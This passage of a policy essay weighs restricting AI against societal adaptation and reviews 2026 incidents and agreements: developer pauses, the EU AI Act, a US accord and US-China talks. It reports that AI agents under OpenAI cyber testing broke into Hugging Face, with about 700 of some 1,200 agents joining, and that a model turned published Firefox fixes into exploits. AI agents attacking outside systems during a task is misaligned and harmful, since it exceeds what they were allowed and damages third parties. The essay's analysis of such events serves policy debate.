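The strongest reason to keep restrictions is that some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to survive. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of AI that lets anyone with a computer design a germ deadlier than a nuclear bomb. It objects that their essay does not address how different such a world would be, but accepts that their resilience policies might still be right.

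Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. They think this could work for software but may fail in biotechnology, where attackers may have a great advantage. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and accepted by the public, and a better AI model does not remove all of the delays this involves.

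Speed is a problem even in computer security. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model could locate the flaws because the fixes had been published. Defenders should still fix software, but they have to get the fixes to users much faster.

According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Toner accepts that her adaptation buffers might be too short. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

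These replies support restriction more as a way to buy time than as a permanent solution. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise present adaptation as a complement to restriction. They observe that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers learn to build it, and that restriction blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

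The remaining disagreement is about capabilities for which no adequate defence will be ready in time. According to the vulnerability argument, a technology that lets many people kill millions requires almost perfect prevention, and a six-month delay only postpones the disaster. Toner's point about falling costs applies to such a capability too, so lasting restriction may be hardest to maintain when it is most valuable. Governments could still restrict something other than the model, such as the DNA or laboratory equipment an attacker needs.

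### Incidents and agreements in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

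This incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor in two ways. Keeping outsiders away from OpenAI's models would not have stopped an attack that started inside OpenAI, and a defender benefited from an open-weight model. But the incident doesn't show that Hugging Face needed an open model, since a closed one might have worked as well. It also doesn't show that other victims would cope. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, as saying that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

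The attack also strengthens the case for overseeing the largest developers. Few organisations can run more than a thousand advanced agents at once, so governments know which ones to monitor for this kind of danger.

Some developers then restrained themselves. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pauses show that companies can stop some work quickly without a law or treaty, at least after an embarrassing incident, but not that they would stop for long. The developers chose what to pause and when to resume, and their decisions did not bind their competitors.

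The pauses also count somewhat against the view that a technology can be governed only when it threatens mass destruction, because they followed a break-in at a company rather than a disaster that killed thousands. The companies may still have acted partly out of fear of what the next incident might do.

The European Union has gone further than voluntary restraint. In August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The act uses compute thresholds, and Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can update them without the full approval of the European Parliament. This partly addresses the problem of outdated thresholds. It is too early to say how effective the rules are, and they can do little about a criminal outside Europe who has already downloaded a model.

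American rules remained weaker. In September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It shows that leading companies will publicly accept some common standards, but not whether they would delay a profitable model if an auditor recommended it. A separate voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models left out open-weight models, according to The Next Web.

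In September, the United States and China also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned another exchange by November. This is some evidence that both governments want to be warned of danger, which Daley's proposal requires. But reporting incidents is much less demanding than letting a rival monitor data centres, and the announcement does not show that either government would accept such monitoring.

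The American and Chinese governments may find it easier to discuss misuse by terrorists and criminals than limits on their own AI. *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, explores whether the two countries could coordinate against such misuse. Neither government would have to give up its most advanced models to keep them from terrorists. But a Chinese company released the most capable open-weight model that AISI tested for cyber skills, so an agreement would probably have to cover what companies can publish as well as who can buy chips.
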